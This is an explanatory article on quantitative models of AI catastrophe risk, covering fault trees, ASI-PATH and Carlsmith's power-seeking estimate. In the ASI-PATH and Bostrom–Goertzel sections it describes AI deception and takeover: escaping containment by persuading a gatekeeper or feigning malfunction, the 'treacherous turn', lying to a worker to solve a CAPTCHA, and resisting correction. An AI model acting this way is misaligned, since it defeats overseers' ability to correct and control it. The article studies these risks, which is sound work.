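# Quantitative models of risk from transformative AI and how they value interventions

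## What a quantitative risk model is and how an intervention enters it

Quantitative models of risk from transformative AI estimate the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and how far some action would lower that chance. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The models often deal with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, though some deal with smaller harms such as the yearly damage from cyberattacks. Researchers, forecasting groups and charitable funders use these models to compare interventions, meaning any actions intended to lower the risk, such as research, safeguards, rules or pauses.

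A risk model is a set of linked events or quantities from which a modeller calculates the probability or size of a harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modelling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which estimates the likelihood and severity of those scenarios. They think each is of little use alone, because estimates made without scenarios leave out parts of the risk, and scenarios by themselves don't help anyone who has to trade one danger against another. They argue that numbers make it easier to compare scenarios, find the step where a safeguard would matter most, and state how uncertain an estimate is. They don't claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones, and they warn that people give too much weight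 to figures that look precise.

Regulators have started to ask for this kind of work. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to carry out "systemic risk modeling" with state-of-the-art methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define those methods and that the field has no consensus on them.

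### Splitting the event into steps

Modellers estimate the risk of a catastrophe from transformative AI by breaking the event into steps and estimating each one separately. They have no past catastrophes to count, as an insurer can count house fires. Some steps resemble things people already know about. Others remain guesswork, but readers can see which ones. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends that engineers split events down to the level of detail with the best failure data, and go further only if a decision concerns a smaller part or if two events are not independent. The exception for decisions matters when valuing interventions, because a model can't represent an intervention's effect on a part of the process that it leaves out.

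Take a chain of three steps, with invented numbers. There is a 0.5 probability that developers build transformative AI within the period of interest. If they do, there is a 0.4 probability of misalignment, which means that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. If developers build a misaligned system, there is a 0.25 probability that people fail to contain it and an existential catastrophe follows. The product is the risk:

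0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 percent.

Each of these inputs is a parameter, and the sequence is one pathway from an AI system to a harm. Carlsmith's six-step estimate of risk from power-seeking AI has the same form.

The 0.4 and the 0.25 are conditional probabilities, or probabilities of an event given that another has happened, so the multiplication is valid even though the steps depend on each other. A misaligned system may well be harder to contain than a sound one, and the 0.25 already accounts for that because it covers only futures in which the system is misaligned. A modeller who instead used the chance of losing control of AI systems in general, say 0.12, would get an incorrect result of 2.4 percent.

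A chain like this has two weaknesses, whatever numbers are used. First, it covers only one pathway. A catastrophe caused by deliberate misuse needs its own chain, and a model without that chain gives a lower bound on the total risk. Second, errors compound. If every parameter's true value is 1.5 times the one used, the risk is 17 percent rather than 5 percent.

Engineers who assess power stations face the same problems, but they can usually keep splitting a station until they reach parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessors can't do this with modern AI systems, because neural networks don't divide into components like pumps and valves. Its method still multiplies a chain of probabilities (that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse does harm), but assessors give coarse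 bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact values.

### Trees, networks and rates

In a fault tree, the modeller starts from the failure, or top event, and works back to the combinations of events that would cause it. NASA advises very small steps. If no water comes out of a faucet, the immediate cause is either a blocked faucet or a lack of water in the pipe behind it, and a burst main comes further down the tree. Logic gates join the events. Under an AND gate all the lower events must happen, so their probabilities multiply, as in the chain above. Under an OR gate any one of them is enough, and if they are independent the formula is

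p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If misuse is an independent route to catastrophe with a probability of 2 percent, the total probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9 percent. This is slightly less than the sum of the two probabilities because both could happen. In an event tree, the modeller works in the opposite direction, starting from an initiating event and following the success or failure of each safeguard forward to the possible outcomes.

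A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. A node for "serious harm" might have arrows from "system is misaligned", "testing was poor" and "someone attacks the system", and the modeller must supply a probability of harm for each of the eight combinations. Ten such yes-or-no causes would have 1,024 combinations, which is one reason people keep these networks small. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who react to each other. Their advantage is that they update estimates consistently when new evidence arrives. For example, if a safety test flags 80 percent of misaligned systems and 20 percent of sound ones, a pass lowers the probability that a system is misaligned from 0.4 to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.48), or about 0.14.

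An influence diagram also contains decisions and the value of outcomes. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes it as a Bayesian network with extra nodes whose values somebody chooses. Modellers can attach such nodes to a fault tree. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) does this for global catastrophic risks (GCRs), with arrows running from two decisions, to redirect asteroids and to stockpile food, to the events they would affect. Redirection affects only asteroids that astronomers can see coming, while the diagram shows that the stockpile would help after an asteroid or comet impact or a nuclear war.

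Hazard rates suit questions about time. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant yearly rate h, the chance of catastrophe over T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. A rate of 0.2 percent a year gives 4.9 percent over 25 years, close to the result of the three-step chain, but the modeller can also calculate what happens if the rate halves after ten years or the dangerous period starts later. The value of delay depends heavily on whether danger builds up with time or comes with each advance in capability, as in Gan's models of pauses, risk ceilings and compute for safety.

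### Where the numbers come from

Test results and incident records supply some parameters. Modellers estimate many of the others through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts. Touzet and colleagues recommend formal protocols, mixed panels whose individual biases partly cancel, and calibration training, so that events an expert considers 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. In one such protocol, the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously so that a dominant personality can't steer the group. A facilitator sends back a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds.

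Good procedure can't replace evidence, though. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no data to calibrate on, and that few people know both AI and a field like biological weapons. They think risk models rely heavily on elicitation partly because tests of AI systems don't measure what the models need.

Experts also disagree, and an individual expert may not want to commit to 0.4. Uncertainty about a probability is called second-order uncertainty, and modellers usually handle it with Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller replaces each single number with a distribution, draws one value at random from each, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. If the probability of misalignment is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and the other two steps stay fixed, the three-step risk ranges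 from 2.5 to 7.5 percent, with a mean of 5 percent.

The modeller has to decide which inputs are correlated, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose two steps each have a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and an expert finds the two values equally plausible. If the two steps' probabilities are independent, the chance that both steps happen averages 0.25. If they are always both high or both low, it averages 0.41. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Accounting for correlations is laborious because a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has forty-five.

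### How an intervention enters

The simplest way for an intervention to enter the model is by lowering a parameter. An alignment research programme might lower the 0.4, and better monitoring might lower the 0.25.

An intervention can also add a branch. Suppose engineers build an emergency shutdown that would work one time in five after everything else has gone wrong. The chain gets a fourth factor of 0.8, the chance that the shutdown fails, and the risk falls from 5 to 4 percent. New branches may also add dangers, and a model that includes only the helpful branch will overstate the intervention's benefit.

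The value of delaying an event is harder to judge. Suppose the chance that developers build transformative AI within the period is 0.5, and a pause lowers it to 0.45. The risk within the period falls from 5 to 4.5 percent. But if the same system arrives a year after the period ends, with the same chance of misalignment, the pause has only delayed the risk. It helps only if people use the time to lower one of the other parameters, or if the delay is valuable in itself. A chain with a fixed end date gives the same result in all these cases, which is the main reason to use hazard rates for pauses.

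Finally, the modeller can add a decision. In an influence diagram, the funder or regulator chooses between options, and the choice can depend on what people have learned by then. The modeller calculates the outcome under each option. This is the most flexible arrangement but also the most demanding, because the modeller must specify how each option would change every event it affects.

Three formulas turn any of these into a comparison. In them, p₀ is the risk without the intervention, p₁ is the risk with it, V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe, and C is the cost of the intervention.

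- Risk reduction = p₀ − p₁
- Net value = (p₀ − p₁) × V − C
- Cost per basis point = C / (p₀ − p₁), with the reduction in basis points

A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. The last formula is popular because it doesn't use V, which people disagree about widely.

Suppose a programme costs 100 million dollars and lowers the probability of misalignment from 0.4 to 0.36. The new risk is 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent. This is a cut of half a percentage point, or 50 basis points, at a cost of 2 million dollars per basis point. But research programmes often fail. If this one has only a 10 percent chance of working and otherwise does nothing, the expected cut is 5 basis points, and the cost rises to 20 million dollars per expected basis point.

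Because the chain is a product, cutting any of its three parameters by a tenth lowers total risk to the same 4.5 percent, so the model's structure gives no reason to prefer work on alignment to work on containment. Any preference has to come from a judgment about which parameter is cheaper to reduce. The programme's value also depends on parameters it doesn't change. A funder who thinks people would fail to contain a misaligned system 5 percent of the time, instead of 25, starts from a total risk of 1 percent, so the same successful programme removes 10 basis points at 10 million dollars each. Two funders can therefore agree on how far the research would lower its target parameter and still disagree fivefold about its cost per basis point.

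The most important input, the drop from 0.4 to 0.36, was assumed rather than measured in an experiment. If the programme would lower the probability only to 0.39, each basis point of risk reduction would cost 8 million dollars even when the programme works.

Real interventions have the same problem. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay, concludes that directly estimating how much risk an intervention avoids is probably too complicated. Most interventions have tiny samples, and few organisations in the field have run randomised trials on their own work. The essay suggests some partial substitutes, such as comparing applicants who barely got into a fellowship with those who barely missed. That comparison could show whether the fellowship changed careers, but it would provide little evidence of how much those careers change the probability of misalignment.

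Some analysts borrow effect sizes from other risks. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* estimates that cutting the probability of human extinction by one basis point would cost between 1.1 billion and 3.5 trillion dollars a year through 2100. It is ultimately about AI, but all its data come from asteroids and climate change. The asteroid calculation assumes that spending 250 million dollars a year on detection and deflection would be 50 percent effective against a danger of one in 100 million a year. Scaling this up to a full basis point, which is far more risk than asteroids pose, gives 58.1 billion dollars a year. The low end of the range comes from geoengineering and the high end from cutting emissions. AI Impacts calls these figures rough and adds that work on a neglected problem such as AI could be much cheaper per unit of risk. That may be right, but a range whose ends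 differ by a factor of about 3,000 is too wide to show whether a particular programme is worth funding. The 2 million dollars of the worked example lies far below the range only because that example uses an invented effect size.

### Learning a number before deciding

If a decision depends on an uncertain parameter, it may be worth studying the parameter first. In decision analysis, the value of information is how much better the decision-maker expects to do by deciding after learning the parameter than by deciding now.

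If V is 100 billion dollars, a basis point is worth 10 million. The programme with a 10 percent chance of working then has expected benefits of 50 million dollars and costs 100 million, so without further information the funder declines. A perfect test would show in advance whether the programme will work. There is a 10 percent chance of a positive result, in which case the funder pays 100 million dollars for benefits of 500 million, a net gain of 400 million. Otherwise the funder keeps the money. The test is therefore worth 0.1 × 400 million, or 40 million dollars.

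Information has this kind of value only if it could change what someone does. If V is 10 billion dollars, a basis point is worth 1 million, so even a programme that works isn't worth its cost, and the test is worth nothing. If V is 300 billion, the funder would have paid for the programme without a test, but the test is still worth 90 million dollars, the money it saves on average by stopping a programme that would have failed.

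Perfect tests don't exist, so results like these set an upper limit on research spending. Barrett makes this point, and also runs into the trouble with V: he cites published values for preventing a global catastrophe that range from 10 billion dollars to infinity. Governments often value safety measures with the value of a statistical life, the amount they treat as worth spending to prevent one expected death, but he doubts that the method suits harms on this scale. His solution is to leave V out and ask how much a funder could spend on research before the total cost per unit of risk reduction became as bad as it was without the research. For a given finding, that amount is

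c_b × (reduction after research) / (reduction before research) − c_a

where c_b is the cost of the option that looked best before the research and c_a the cost of the option that looks best after it. The value of the research is the average over all the findings it might produce. In effect the formula prices a basis point at what the funder would otherwise have paid. In the example that price is 20 million dollars, and perfect information comes out at 0.1 × (50 × 20 million − 100 million), again 90 million dollars.

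Barrett tries the method on the asteroid and food-stockpile decisions with a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs. In his model, tracking and redirecting asteroids costs 7.5 billion dollars, and storing a year's food for all of humanity costs 1.8 trillion. When the model includes nuclear war, the stockpile is on average about two and a half times as cost-effective as asteroid redirection, and it is more cost-effective in 80 percent of the runs. Without nuclear war, asteroid redirection is about twenty times as cost-effective as the stockpile, and it is more cost-effective in 99.9 percent of the runs. Perfect information is worth 2 billion dollars with nuclear war included and 400 million without it. Barrett calls the example notional, which fits his assumption that each measure would reduce each risk it affects by anywhere from 10 to 90 percent.

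## Barrett and Baum's fault tree of a superintelligence catastrophe

In 2016 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model (ASI-PATH), a fault tree of one much-discussed route to catastrophe. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the model's scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. The seed AI produces a more intelligent AI, which produces a still more intelligent one, until an ASI results. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the period of growth is called the takeoff. The ASI then gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world completely, and uses it to cause a major global catastrophe such as human extinction.

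Barrett and Baum don't define a major global catastrophe, except to say that an ASI's power over humanity doesn't count as one by itself, which they admit is contestable. Their top event doesn't quite match existential catastrophe, because it leaves out a peaceful but permanent loss of human control and could include disasters from which humanity recovers.

### Down the tree

The top event has an AND gate under it, so a catastrophe requires that an ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage and acts unsafely. Each of these events has its own AND gate with three conditions.

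An ASI gains the advantage if:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible,
- someone builds a seed AI, and
- containment fails.

It acts unsafely if:

- human attempts to make its goals safe fail,
- it doesn't make its own goals safe, and
- nothing deters it.

This catastrophe can happen only if all six conditions hold, so its probability is the product of the six conditional probabilities. If each is 0.8, the risk is 26 percent.

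OR gates appear lower in the tree, where several routes lead to the same event. Someone could build a seed AI by creating a new design, by emulating a whole human brain in software, or by some unlisted method. The new designs include an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence and one that is worse than humans at most things but excellent at AI research. Whole brain emulation needs an AND gate, because engineers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the simulation.

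Suppose those three steps have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Emulation then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. If a new design has a probability of 0.3 and the unlisted routes 0.05, and the routes are independent, the chance of a seed AI is 1 − 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.95, or 0.43. A regulator who halves the chance of a new design lowers this only to 0.31, because the other routes could still produce a seed AI. At an AND gate, by contrast, halving any one of the multiplied probabilities halves the result.

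The gate under containment is less clear. Containment includes limits on takeoff, which stop an AI from becoming superintelligent, and measures that keep a finished ASI from gaining power. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either fails, which describes an OR gate, but they go on to restate this as an AI taking off and then escaping containment, which describes an AND gate. AND makes more sense, because an ASI that stays contained has no strategic advantage. The choice can change an estimate considerably. If takeoff limits fail with probability 0.5 and measures to contain a finished ASI fail with probability 0.4, the AND gate gives 0.2 and the OR gate gives 0.7.

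The two parts of containment branch further. A takeoff can be hard (too fast for people to intervene) or soft (slow enough that they can). Either kind could come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Containment of a finished ASI fails if its developers never set it up or if the ASI gets out, perhaps by persuading a gatekeeper or pretending to malfunction.

### Gates that could be either AND or OR

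Barrett and Baum are least sure how people could make an ASI's goals safe, so they model it in two ways. One version sorts the attempts by how they fail. Developers might try to prove mathematically before launch that the goals will stay safe, train the AI during takeoff somewhat as parents raise a child, or do something else. Each approach could fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation has errors, an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Each failure could happen before or during takeoff, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 events at the bottom of the tree.

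The other version sorts the attempts by safety measure. Developers could build four kinds of measure into the seed AI: goals that end up safe, goals that don't change during self-improvement, openness to correction during takeoff, and anything else that helps. They could also take measures during takeoff. Barrett and Baum label two of the gates "AND/OR?" because they don't know which type is right. An AND gate is the more hopeful case, because every measure has to fail before the goals become unsafe. With an OR gate, a single failure is enough, so every measure has to work. For example, safe goals may be useless if they change during takeoff.

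If each of the four built-in measures has an independent 0.3 chance of failing, the overall failure probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent, with an AND gate and 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest that a modeller could assign a probability to each type of gate. Equal probabilities would give 38 percent, which is far from the result with either gate.

The type of gate also changes the value of an intervention. If research halves the chance that one of the four measures fails, the overall failure probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 percent under an AND gate and from 76 to 71 percent under an OR gate. The reduction in percentage points is about thirteen times as large under OR, although most of the risk remains.

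### The five interventions

The influence-diagram part of ASI-PATH adds five decisions, with arrows from each to the events it could change. One concerns confinement, which means restrictions built into an AI system, such as keeping it disconnected from the outside world. Another concerns enforcement, in which some AIs stop others from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

| Intervention | Events it acts on | Problems that Barrett and Baum raise |
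|---|---|---|
| Review boards for risky research | Creation of each type of seed AI; creation of an ASI without containment | Boards may misjudge projects and miss secret or foreign ones |
| Encouraging safety research | All 30 ways of failing to make goals safe | Funders must know which research lowers the risk |
| Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces | The three kinds of soft takeoff | The technology may come too late, and enhanced humans might build an unsafe ASI |
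| Confinement | Escape of an ASI from containment | The ASI may find a way out that the designers didn't foresee |
| Enforcement by other AIs | Escape of an ASI from containment | The enforcing AIs need both the motive and the ability |

An intervention has a separate arrow to each bottom event because its effect may differ from one event to another. For example, review boards might work well against an AI that partly copies the brain, since building one could require a large dedicated project, but they might do little about an AI that emerges from existing networks such as the internet.

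The arrows mostly show intended benefits. For example, human enhancement has no arrow to the creation of a seed AI, although Barrett and Baum warn that enhanced humans might build a dangerous one. They call their choice of arrows illustrative.

### What a ranking would need

The 2016 paper gives no probabilities for its events or its "AND/OR?" gates, no estimates of how much any intervention would change an event's probability, and no costs. Barrett and Baum treated every event as true or false because they thought rigorous estimates would take much more research.

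To rank the five interventions, an analyst would need a probability for every bottom event, a changed probability for every arrow (safety research alone has thirty), and the cost of each intervention. The analyst would then recalculate the top event once for each intervention and work out the cost per basis point.

A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), describes how to get the probabilities. It recommends asking ASI experts about the model's structure and experts in technological forecasting about the numbers. Experts can state a belief as the number of successes they would expect in a set of imagined trials. If one says 9 in 10 and another says 4 in 10, the analyst can add these to get 13 in 20, or 0.65. The analyst can also give more weight to a more credible expert. But Barrett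 and Baum warn against combining estimates from experts whose fundamental assumptions differ, because the average hides why they disagree.

ASI-PATH has catch-all branches for other kinds of seed AI, other attempts at safety and other failures. These keep the tree formally complete, but any expert would struggle to estimate the probability of events that nobody has described. Jackson and colleagues make the related argument that classical risk assessment suits AI poorly because it assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. Barrett and Baum are more optimistic, and think that an ASI catastrophe, like other technological disasters, would still result from events and conditions that people can analyse. They also think that a tree without numbers can help people communicate, find the main uncertainties and choose which warning signs to monitor.

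### Bostrom against Goertzel

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) assigned numbers to the top of the tree in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used published arguments between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who disagree about three of the six conditions.

On containment, Bostrom thinks an AI with bad values could behave well until it is strong enough to take over, which he calls the treacherous turn. Goertzel thinks an AI below human level couldn't keep up this deception, so people would notice its bad values in time. On human attempts to make goals safe, Bostrom argues that simple goals are much easier to build than humanlike ones. Goertzel accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but doesn't think they are extraordinarily hard. They also disagree about whether an AI would improve its own values.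 Bostrom expects it to protect the goals it has, since keeping them is a good way to achieve them. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, though he concedes that these could allow much that people today would find abhorrent.

Baum and colleagues chose all the numbers themselves. They tried to represent each man's position faithfully, then weighted the two positions by how plausible they found each one.

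| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to make goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| ASI doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | | 0.25 |

The bottom row is the product of the three conditions, with the other three set to 1. Most of the fivefold gap between Bostrom and Goertzel comes from the two conditions about goals. Their positions differ by a factor of 2.25 on human attempts and 1.9 on the AI's own values. They differ by a factor of only 1.2 on containment because spotting bad values is just one part of containing an AI.

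Equal weights give 26 percent, which is close to Barrett and Baum's own 25 percent only because they lean towards Goertzel on two conditions and towards Bostrom on the other, and the effects nearly cancel. The calculation also treats the three disputes as independent. If there is a 50 percent chance that Bostrom is right about all three and a 50 percent chance that Goertzel is, the risk is 31 percent. The average also combines the views of two people with different fundamental assumptions, which the companion chapter advises against. The MTAIR project later mapped a wider range of such disputes.

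Some of the reasoning is now dated. Baum and colleagues put a weight of 0.9 on Goertzel's view of containment partly because the AI systems of 2017 were far from able to outwit people by lying. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) describes a language model that claimed to have a vision impairment so that a human worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it, and studies in which more advanced models were better at deception. Still, reversing the weights on containment raises the total only from 25 to 29 percent.

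Setting the other conditions to 1 matters more. Baum and colleagues say that they chose these values without justification and that the chance of anyone building a seed AI is probably far below 1. If that chance is 0.2, their result falls from 25 to 5 percent. They also warn that both men could be wrong and that many of their estimates could be off by orders of magnitude.

Baum and colleagues also apply the model to the practical question of how strictly to confine an AI. Strong confinement should make containment more likely to succeed, but it might also keep the AI from learning human values through contact with people. The 2016 diagram has no arrow for this side effect. Bostrom favours strict isolation, and Goertzel argues that an open project would be safer. Baum and colleagues don't estimate how either probability changes with the strength of confinement, but their numbers are consistent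 with both men's preferences. If confinement cut the chance of containment failure by a fifth, it would lower the total risk in Bostrom's column however much it hindered learning, because the chance that humans fail to make goals safe is already 0.9 and can't rise by more than about a ninth. In Goertzel's column, the same confinement would raise the total risk if it increased the chance of failing to make goals safe from 0.4 to anything above 0.5.

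### Routes outside the tree

Barrett and Baum make the possibility of recursive self-improvement one of their six conditions rather than assuming it, and they cite researchers who doubt it. Every path in the tree runs through that condition, so a sceptic who gives it a probability of zero gets a total risk of zero. They acknowledge that other AI scenarios could also do great harm, but they chose this one because it had already received enough attention to deserve separate treatment.

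Their companion chapter uses an OR gate to add a second route, in which people build an ASI directly. Both routes still require a superintelligence that can dominate the world. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) sets a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which means enough power to put human society at risk of catastrophe. An AI that acted too early and failed to take over might still kill hundreds of millions of people.

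ASI-PATH also barely covers several AI systems acting at once. Barrett and Baum write of "one or more" ASIs, but the tree follows a single takeoff, and Baum and colleagues leave multiple launches to future research. If three ASIs each had an independent 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 58 percent. The risks probably wouldn't be independent, since the first ASI to gain a decisive advantage could stop the others.

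AI systems may be able to take over without a takeoff. Baum distinguishes a rapid takeover by one system from a gradual takeover by many, in which people hand over more and more of the economy and critical infrastructure until they can no longer manage without the AI systems. He thinks self-improvement may matter most for the rapid kind. Like ASI-PATH, his 2024 model multiplies the probability that AI systems could take over by the probability of a catastrophe if they could, but it doesn't require the systems to be superintelligent. He considers the theory too uncertain to quantify the model fully.

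The missing routes affect how a funder would value interventions, as well as the size of the total. A programme to keep people able to run power grids and food supplies without AI might help against a gradual takeover, but ASI-PATH has no event for it to act on, so its calculated benefit would be zero.

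## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of risk from power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) assigns a probability to every step of an argument for catastrophe, which Barrett and Baum didn't do for their fault tree. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. His argument doesn't require recursive self-improvement or a single system that dominates the world. It starts from the idea that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable system that plans ahead has a reason to seek it. Unlike a leaking nuclear reactor, such systems will resist correction if people lose control of them and their objectives are bad.

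Carlsmith's threshold is the "APS system", which has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the model is reasonably accurate about what gaining or keeping power would achieve.

An APS system wouldn't have to transform the world, so this threshold is different from transformative AI.

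### The six premises

Each probability is conditional on all the premises above it, and the deadline for all of them is 2070.

| Premise | Probability | What Carlsmith weighs |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | His own forecast, which draws on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning and awareness seem useful for many tasks, but collections of specialised systems might do instead |
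| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Tests may catch most problems, but systems may deceive and developers may take risks |
| High-impact failures: deployed systems seek power and do over 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, though smaller failures should give warning |
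| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, but a world with such failures is already in trouble |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He has thought about this one least |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent.

The alignment premise compares the difficulty of building a safe system with the difficulty of building an unsafe one that still looks good enough to deploy. Carlsmith expects that making a system safe in every possible situation would be very hard. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and developers can limit its abilities and surroundings as well as shape its objectives. He also considers how often an unsafe system would look good enough to deploy. These considerations lower his estimate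 for the premise to 40 percent.

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. The product ranges from about 1 percent with low-end values for every premise to about 40 percent with high-end values. His central estimate varies between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he has in mind. The product is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because it leaves out cases where someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

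By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He announced the change without explaining it or giving new numbers for the premises. A possible reason appears in his replies to *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carlsmith wrote that he was thinking of revising the disempowerment premise, because futures with a trillion dollars of damage and futures with full disempowerment may overlap more than he had assumed. Raising that premise alone from 40 to 78 percent would bring the total to 10 percent.

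In a separate essay, Carlsmith notes that nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their own probability will later double. His own estimate of the risk at least doubled in 13 months. A funder who used the 2021 figure would have valued any proportional cut in the risk at most half as much as the 2022 figure implies.

### What reviewers and superforecasters thought

Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their estimates. Their overall probabilities range from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, with a median just under 3 percent. The reviewers aren't a representative sample of experts, and Carlsmith warns that most of the people he talks to about these issues already worry about them.

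Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions, about the same premises. They answered alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and gave final answers in May 2023. The table shows their median estimates alongside those of Carlsmith and seven of the reviewers, in percent.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
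|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
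| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

The superforecasters give the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith does. Multiplying their medians for the first four premises gives a 10 percent chance of a trillion-dollar failure, close to Carlsmith's 13.5 percent. They disagree mainly about whether such a failure would lead to disempowerment, which Carlsmith considers 40 percent likely and the superforecasters 5 percent.

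The reviewers also disagree about this premise. Aschenbrenner thinks people could correct failures fairly easily, with help from other AI systems, better cybersecurity and control over computing power, unless AI improves explosively or many systems deceive people together for a long time. Soares doubts that people would get many chances to correct failures, because he thinks few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. He also expects society to waste any warning it gets, and points out that the coronavirus pandemic didn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but replies that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and still provoked strong reactions. He would expect research bans and intense international coordination if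 a rogue AI killed 50 million people.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, their track record is weaker on questions decades away, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. He also considers the catastrophe premise largely a question of ethics, and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on ethics. That seems right, but the premise explains little of the gap. Replacing their 40 percent for it with his 95 percent raises the product of their medians only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

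Some readers independently reached totals close to Carlsmith's. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he estimated the probability of each premise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got a total of 3 percent. He later thought it should be about 4 percent.

All these inputs date from 2021 to 2023, and newer forecasts bear most directly on the timelines premise. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, according to its list of AGI questions. If the timelines premise were certain and nothing else changed,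 Carlsmith's total would rise only to 7.9 percent. But an earlier arrival would leave less time to work on alignment, and Soares would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

### Whether long chains push the estimate down

Soares also objects more broadly to the method, arguing that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities and so give each step something near 50 percent. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6 percent and three to 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these two figures and worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this error the multiple stage fallacy.

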